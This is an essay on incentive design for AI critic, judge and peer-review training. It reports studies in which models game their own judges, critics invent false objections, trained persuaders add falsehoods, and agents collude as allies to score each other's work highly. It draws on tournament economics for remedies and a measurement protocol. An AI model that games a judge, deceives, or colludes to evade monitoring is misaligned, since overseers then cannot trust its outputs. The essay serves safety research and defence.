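Zhou trained a small model on school mathematics problems and limited its reasoning so that it made many mistakes. The model also acted as the judge, and its verdicts on its own answers were the reward. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at only about 20%. The model had learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though it accepted an answer only if all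 three agreed.

Asking the judge to recompute the solution didn't help much either, as the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. The order matters because a judge with someone else's answer in mind tends to arrive at the same answer, while one that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake.

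The same procedure would prevent false objections from changing a judge's verdict, because the judge would compare the proposer's answer only with its own. But valid objections couldn't change the verdict either, and the judge would reject right answers whenever its own answer was wrong. This is acceptable for problems the judge can solve, where it needs a critic least.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the hard grid puzzles by itself, so a judge that trusted only its own solutions would have rejected most of the correct answers. With a critic's help, it misjudged only 8.3% of answers. It could often check whether a stated rule fitted the examples, even though it couldn't find the rule behind most puzzles. So a judge can resist a false objection without being able to solve the problem, as long as the objection is specific enough to check.

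### When the critic can prove its point

A critic under pressure to win will use a true objection if it can find one that works. Arcadia Alignment's experiment selected the most damaging of ten critiques instead of training a critic. This selection had almost no benefit on average, but it improved the accuracy of the chosen programs on five of the ten programming questions. The strongest critiques of those programs tended to contain an input on which the program failed, while in the weaker ones the critic looked for such an input without finding it.

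On one question, selection made things worse. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine, and it searched by repeatedly discarding part of the range. Even the strongest critique contained no failing case. It was right that the search could discard the best option, but its main numerical example had two wrong costs and ended with the program giving the right answer.

The program does fail on at least one input. Suppose a factory has to process 20 items. One kind of machine handles 10 items and costs 10, and the other handles 6 and costs 7. Two of the first kind are enough and cost 20, but the program discards that option early and returns a cost of 24. A critic that found this case would have given the judge an error it could confirm with a few lines of arithmetic. Without it, the judge had to choose between critiques that sounded equally confident, and selection could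 only favour the one that made the program sound worst.

The same critics also show that false objections can weaken a true one within a single critique of a wrong answer. They couldn't reason privately, so they often listed several supposed flaws, rejected them and only then found a real one. Arcadia Alignment reports that by this point the judge was very suspicious.

These results are suggestive at most, because they come from a few questions and the judge had to answer with a single word. On the programming tasks, though, letting one judge reason before answering had little influence on the effect of selecting critiques.

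### Training to please an audience that can't check

Real training can produce false claims even when competitors never criticise each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people with different personalities each chose the message they preferred, and training made the model more likely to write like the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

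Another model then compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before training and after the second kind of training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| False claims in election messages | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist language in election messages | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
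| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The largest relative increase, 188.6%, was a rise of only about three percentage points, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The training also had some effect on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

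The falsehoods were often small. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and a post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The election messages come closest to attacks on a rival. One candidate's message changed from a general promise to defend the Constitution into a warning about the "radical progressive left's assault" on it.

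The models described their own product or candidate and couldn't review or alter the competing message, so this isn't sabotage in the strict sense. It more closely resembles a debate before a judge who can't check the claims. The simulated audience saw only the two messages, so an invented detail carried no penalty and sometimes made a pitch more attractive. The exception is the Llama model's social media posts, which became more popular while containing fewer false claims. An audience that can't check claims therefore doesn't always reward false ones.

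El and Zou attribute the increases in misrepresentation to competition, but their experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of rewarding audience approval. They didn't test an audience that rated one message at a time, or one that could read the source. The training could be repeated with the same competition but with an audience that can read the product description. If misrepresentation then stopped rising, the audience's earlier inability to check claims would be the more likely cause.

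## Keeping the contest while limiting sabotage

Even when nobody can check every claim, a developer can change the contest to limit sabotage. A critic has reason to attack a rival's good work if the critic gains when the rival does badly, can affect the rival's measured result, and loses nothing by making a false claim. Economists have proposed ways to weaken each condition and have tested several on people, but AI researchers have tested few of them in training.

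### Making victory worth less

Lazear's remedy was a smaller gap between prizes, which reduces sabotage but also makes people work less hard. Employers seem to take the risk of sabotage into account. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, students acting as employers chose tournament pay in about 85% of rounds when sabotage was impossible, but in 59% when workers could sabotage each other.

Shrinking every reward by the same factor has no effect under GRPO, so a developer would have to mix the reward for winning with a reward for something else. Suppose a share w of the critic's reward depends on the judge rejecting the answer, and the rest on the judge reaching the correct verdict. If a false objection to a correct answer raises the chance of rejection by 0.2, it adds 0.2 × w to the critic's expected reward for winning and subtracts 0.2 × (1 − w) from its expected reward for correct verdicts.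 Such objections therefore increase the critic's total expected reward only if w is above one half, however easily the judge is fooled. Valid objections to wrong answers increase both parts of the reward.

However, the second part requires known answers. A developer who knows the answers to 60% of the problems could reward correct verdicts on those and rejections on the rest. A critic that couldn't tell which problems had known answers would lose on average by inventing flaws. Kenton and colleagues tried each reward separately but don't report combining them.

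### Prizes that depend on joint output

A tournament can also reduce the payoff from sabotage by shrinking the prize when total output falls. *Do Output-Dependent Prizes Alleviate the Sabotage Problem in Tournaments?* (Glökler, Pull and Stadler, 2022) tested this on 123 students in groups of three. Each student chose an effort level from 0 to 40 and could also raise or lower the output of both rivals by up to 40. A level x of effort, help or sabotage cost x²/80. A random draw then raised or lowered each student's output by up to 45.

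Some groups competed for fixed prizes of 54 for first place and 10.8 for second. In the others, the winner received half of the group's joint output and the runner-up a tenth.

With fixed prizes, one more unit of effort or sabotage raises the chance of coming first by 1/90, which is worth 54/90 = 0.6. The marginal cost of either is x/40, where x is the number of units chosen, so selfish students would choose 24 units of each. With variable prizes, if everyone chooses 24 units of effort and no sabotage, joint output averages 72 and the first prize is 36. A unit of sabotage would then gain the saboteur 36/90 = 0.4 by raising the chance of winning. But it would also cut each rival's output by one unit and the two prizes by 1.2 in total, of which the saboteur can expect to bear a third, or 0.4. The gain and loss cancel out, so nobody has a reason to sabotage.

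| | Fixed prizes | Prizes tied to joint output |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| Average change to each rival's output | −4.5 | +6.1 |
| Students who chose sabotage | 49% | 24% |
| Students who chose help | 30% | 61% |
| Output per student | 25.7 | 39.2 |
| Prize money per student | 21.6 | 23.8 |

Under both rules, the students were kinder than the theory predicts, perhaps because the instructions called the options "help" and "sabotage". But both groups read the same instructions, so the wording can't explain the difference between them. The students also played only one round, so they had no chance to learn how to exploit the rule.

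A simpler version adds a team bonus to an ordinary tournament. In the model from *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives* (Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring, 2019), people help each other less as the reward for rank grows, and a bonus proportional to the whole team's output counteracts this.

AI agents that answer questions and review each other could similarly compete for a reward that grows with the quality of the group's final answer. Somebody outside the group would have to measure that quality, because if the measure were just the sum of the agents' scores for each other, the agents could raise it by overrating everyone, much as the reviewers in the study by Xue and colleagues learned to approve everything.

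In comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers say they want to test debates in which both sides can gain, as well as zero-sum ones, under pressure to win. They warn that this could be expensive.

### More contestants, or outsiders

Few studies have tested Konrad's argument that sabotage fades in large contests. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite one experiment in which the number of contestants made no difference, but each act of sabotage there harmed every opponent, so his argument didn't apply. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, increasing the group from four models to ten did not significantly change how competitively they behaved. But those models were reacting to a threat in a prompt and had no trained reward to weigh against it.

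Chen suggested enlarging the contest in a different way, by letting a firm fill a post from outside. Employees can outwork an external candidate but can't sabotage one. Suppose a worker must beat both a colleague and an outsider to be promoted, and has an independent 50% chance of beating each. The worker's chance of promotion is then 25%. Sabotage that raises the chance of beating the colleague to 60% raises the chance of promotion to 30%, while effort that raises both chances to 60% raises it to 36%. Without the outsider, sabotage and effort would each raise the chance of promotion to 60%.

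A developer could add answers from a fixed model to each ranking and not let the contestants review them. This would take few extra resources, but the outside answers would have to be about as good as the contestants'. If they were much worse, they would change nothing, and if they were much better, no contestant would win and the contestants would learn little. This method also wouldn't help with critics that only raise objections.

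### Taking the scores out of rivals' hands

Lazear also proposed keeping contestants apart so that they find it harder to interfere with each other, for example by having employees in different offices compete. When contestants mark each other's work, the equivalent is to have someone else mark it, as in the version of the envelope experiment where the bonus did make students work harder.

For AI agents, this means using separate reviewers whose reward doesn't depend on the ranking. The developer then has to run more models and decide how to reward the reviewers.

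*MADA-RL* (2026) keeps the rivalry but removes the critic's power over its rivals. Several generators answer a question, and the critic reads their answers and gives its own. The main part of its training signal is

2 × (critic's correctness − generators' average accuracy)

where correctness is 1 or 0. The generators' accuracy comes from answers collected before the critic trains, so the critic can't lower it. If 75% of the generators' answers were right, the critic scores 0.5 for a right answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. If only 25% were right, it scores 1.5 or −0.5. The critic therefore gains most by being right when the generators are wrong, and it can't gain anything by making them look worse. But this works only for questions with known answers, and it trains the critic to correct answers, not to write objections that a judge can check.

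### Two groups that judge each other

Contestants can also keep reviewing each other if the contest uses *impartial selection*. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) defines this as selection under rules where an agent's chance of being selected doesn't depend on the scores it gives to others.

Suppose six agents, A to F, compete for two places, and their answers deserve scores of 9, 7, 4, 8, 6 and 3. Each agent scores the other five, and the two with the highest averages win. If everyone is honest, A and D win. But B, who would finish third, can give D a zero. D's average then falls from 8 to 6.4, and B takes second place with 7.

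Now suppose A, B and C are in one group and D, E and F are in another. Each agent scores only the other group, and the best agent in each group gets a place. If B gives D a zero, D's average falls to 5.3 and E takes D's place with 6. B still loses to A, because only D, E and F decide who wins B's group.

B no longer has a motive to cheat, but it can do as much damage as before. This matters because language models can be hostile to outsiders without gaining from it, as in the simulated conference. If agents marked down everyone in the other group equally, that group's ranking wouldn't change. Assigning agents to groups at random and hiding their names would probably reduce the remaining risk.

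The rule can also pick the wrong winners. If D's answer deserved 6.5 instead of 8, A and B would be the best two agents, but D would still get a place. When six agents are split at random into two groups of three, the best two end up in the same group 40% of the time.

*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem by letting stronger groups win more places. Each reviewer divides exactly one point among agents outside its own group, so it can't change its own group's share of the points. That share determines the group's share of the places. The method works only with three or more groups, because with two, each gives all its points to the other. In one of the paper's examples, four groups compete for five places and earn 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 places. Each group gets one place, and the group that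 earned 1.55 has a 55% chance of winning the fifth in a lottery. In simulations, this rule selected more of the best agents than other impartial rules did.

Some randomness seems to be necessary. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) recounts a proof that impartial rules without a lottery must sometimes choose an agent that nobody nominated, even though others have nominations. Suppose a rule must pick one of two agents, A and B, and it picks A when each nominates the other. Because the rule is impartial, B can't win by withdrawing its nomination of A, so A must still win, although only B now has a nomination.

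The US National Science Foundation has tried a different solution. In a pilot described by Aziz and colleagues, applicants reviewed each other's proposals and earned bonus points for agreeing with the consensus. The bonus offsets the temptation to mark rivals down, but it rewards reviewers for guessing what others will say. A model trained on such a bonus would probably learn to give the most common verdict.

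A developer could easily split a group of AI agents in two. The training experiments with critics haven't included such a split, and it doesn't suit a debate, where the critic isn't competing for a place in a ranking.

### Hiding the standings

Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that the most important policy may be to tell contestants less about each other. In the experiment where the leader became the main target, contestants worked harder in the early stages if nobody learned who was ahead. An organiser can't hide the leader's identity for long when the same people compete repeatedly, because they remember who won.

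*neuralFOMO* (2025) tests language models for similar behaviour. A model chooses how many points it and a peer receive, then chooses again after learning whether it is ahead or behind. One set of options includes taking 5 points while the peer gets 7, and taking −1 while the peer gets −6. The second option leaves the model six points worse off but puts it five ahead of the peer instead of two behind. Across the eight models tested, envious choices appeared in some situations but not in others.

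In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve models set questions, answered them and judged each other's answers, and the scores changed measurably when the models could see who had written an answer. Hiding names takes almost no effort, so developers also have little reason not to do it.

However, a critic trained to win will attack even when it doesn't know the standings. Anonymity also removes the fear of retaliation, which restrained people in experiments. Losing that restraint may be acceptable, because Chowdhury and Gürtler also report that retaliation can escalate until everyone is worse off.

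### Punishing detected sabotage

Penalties seem to restrain people, as the judo rule change suggests, but they can be too weak if detection is rare. In the conference simulated by Li and colleagues, the organisers audit 1% of dishonest reviews and suspend the reviewer from submitting for two rounds. An author with about 0.3 acceptances per round would lose 0.6 of an acceptance if caught, so the average loss per dishonest review is 0.006. In the earlier example, pushing out a competitor's paper was worth 1/80 of an acceptance, or 0.0125. Sabotage would benefit the author on average if it succeeded more than about half the time.

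Language models don't always respond sensibly to penalties. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents who could see each other's standings competed for points by choosing what to post online. Agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after moderators removed one of their posts, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. Some of this gap must reflect which agents had posts removed, since the two worst chose harmful content about 90% of the time and lost many posts. But nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices, so they were also misjudging which choices would score best. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the model making that judgement.

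An organiser can also take the prize from a saboteur and give it to the next-ranked contestant. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite theoretical work on cheating which finds that this deters more wrongdoing than cancelling the prize. An honest contestant might win if someone else is caught, and anyone who cheats risks losing that chance. With several critics per answer, a developer could transfer the reward for a false objection to a critic that had called the answer correct. But critics would gain from getting each other's objections overturned, including valid ones.

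### Letting the proposer accuse the critic

The team that ran the Qwen experiment suggested two changes after seeing its critics object to every solution. One was a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. The proposer is already familiar with its own solution and has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in the critique, so the developer wouldn't have to pay for audits.

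But the proposer also has a strong incentive to call a valid objection spurious. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, proposers that could reply learned to accuse the critic even though no penalty was at stake.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a valid objection raises the judge's chance of rejecting a wrong answer by 0.3, and a false one raises the judge's chance of rejecting a correct answer by 0.2. The proposer calls every objection spurious, and the critic loses 0.5 whenever the judge agrees. At first, the judge agrees with the proposer on 70% of false objections and 30% of valid ones. Later, the proposer becomes so persuasive that the judge agrees on 80% of both.

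| Critic's average gain from objecting | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| False objection | 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
| Valid objection | 0.3 − 0.15 = +0.15 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |

The penalty works as intended at first, but it later stops honest critics from objecting too, and wrong answers then go unchallenged. A penalty of 2 would have this effect from the start, because the critic would lose an average of 0.6 in penalties to gain 0.3.

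The developer could also penalise the proposer for accusations that fail, but the judge would still decide which ones fail, and a judge that accepts false objections may also accept false accusations. The penalty is much safer when a validator settles the dispute, or when the proposer has to point to something easy to confirm, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in its solution.

### Final statements at the same time

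The Qwen team also suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer has the last word and neither side can tailor its closing argument to the other's.

This wouldn't fully prevent the Qwen critics' tactic of agreeing first and attacking later. A critic could still save its objection for the final statement, and the proposer couldn't answer it because both write their final statements at the same time. The developer would also need to ban new objections in the final statement and have a judge or filter enforce the ban. Even then, nobody could correct a false claim in either final statement.

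The Qwen team had not tested either change when it proposed them, and it didn't know whether fixes like these would make the design robust or whether each would just reveal a subtler problem.

### When reviewers go easy

Reducing rivalry can make reviewers too lenient. If an agent's reward doesn't depend on its reviews, as under an impartial rule, training gives it no reason to search hard for mistakes, because it could score just as well by approving everything.

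Empty approval is already a problem with weak reviewers. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a system in which one model solves a problem, another reviews the solution and the first then revises it. The weakest reviewer often restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct. In one case, it confirmed an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133. In another case, a reviewer misapplied a theorem about circles and persuaded the solver to change a correct answer of 17 to 7. The researchers chose these cases for their clarity, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen.

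Reviewers may also become lenient if they work on the same problem for too long. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for open mathematical problems in which a critic checks successive versions of a proof. On one problem, a critic that remembered the earlier exchanges accepted versions of the solution at seven points. A fresh critic rejected all of them, and human referees judged the final solution incomplete. This evidence comes from only one problem, but starting a new critic without the history is an easy precaution.

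Agents that meet repeatedly can also trade favours. When Li and colleagues let DeepSeek agents choose allies, the agents gave their allies' papers the top score in 69% to 93% of reviews, depending on the run. Random assignment makes such deals much less useful. If a paper has 4 reviewers from a pool of 10,000 and its author has 19 allies, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is

4 × 19 / 9,999 ≈ 0.008

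In simulations, a ring of 20 won only 0.24% of its papers through collusion when papers were assigned at random. When reviewers could request particular papers and the organisers granted 30% of allies' requests, the figure was 71%, and a larger pool gave no protection. Dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores removed about a third of a ring's advantage in small pools.

Copies of one model might approve each other's mistakes even without a deal, because they have the same habits and blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute lists two related questions as open problems: how to stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them, and what it means for two models to be independent.

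Communication among people can reduce sabotage. When Harbring and Irlenbusch let the employer and workers send each other messages, average sabotage fell by more than half and output more than doubled. The groups often agreed on high, equal pay in return for hard work. The employer could read every message and benefited from the agreement, and the researchers saw no sign that workers agreed to take turns winning with little effort. But AI agents that can communicate privately might make agreements that benefit them at the developer's expense.

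A constant-sum debate protects against collusion, but rewards tied to joint output weaken that protection because both sides can gain together. A developer who reduces rivalry therefore needs to watch for leniency as well as false objections.

### Measuring false objections

A developer can test for both problems without knowing the answers to most training problems. A small set of answers that experts have already checked is enough:

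1. Collect correct answers written by the proposer, along with a similar number of wrong ones.
2. Mix them in with ordinary answers, so that the critic can't recognise the test, and don't train on the results.
3. Record how often the critic objects to the correct answers, and how often the judge then rejects them.
4. Show the judge the same answers without the critic's objections.
5. Record how often the critic finds the real error in the wrong answers.
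6. Repeat this before training and at regular intervals during it.

The first step is hard because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), an AI critic reviewed 195 solutions with correct final answers, without knowing which answers were correct, and judged 181 of the solutions flawed. People checked 20 of these verdicts, including eight confident rejections, and agreed with all of them. The researchers had selected the solutions for audit, so the rate doesn't apply to solutions in general. But if a developer had treated these solutions as correct, most of the critic's valid objections would have counted as false. Experts therefore need to check the reasoning too, unless the critic is told to judge only the final answer.

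The measurement before training matters because critics make mistakes even when they have no incentive to. The critic in *ProofCouncil* rejected one solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct and in need of only minor revisions.

Counting objections alone could be misleading. Suppose two critics each review the same 1,000 correct answers.

| | Critic that objects often | Critic that objects rarely |
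|---|---|---|
| Correct answers it objects to | 800 | 200 |
| Share of those that the judge rejects | 12% | 45% |
| Share the judge rejects without the objection | 10% | 10% |
| Additional wrongful rejections | 16 | 70 |

The second critic makes a quarter as many false objections but causes more than four times as many wrongful rejections. If engineers had to read the objections, the first critic would still waste more of their time.

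Results on the wrong answers show whether a remedy has only made the critic object less often. If false objections fall from 80% to 20% but the critic also finds half as many real errors, the developer has probably made objecting too risky or given the critic too little reason to look for errors.

Researchers can also use the same checked answers to compare reward rules, as in the direct test of two critics described earlier. If one rule led to wrongful rejections of 10% of correct answers and another to 15%, a test using a separate set of answers for each rule would need about 680 answers per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both rules on the same answers usually requires fewer.
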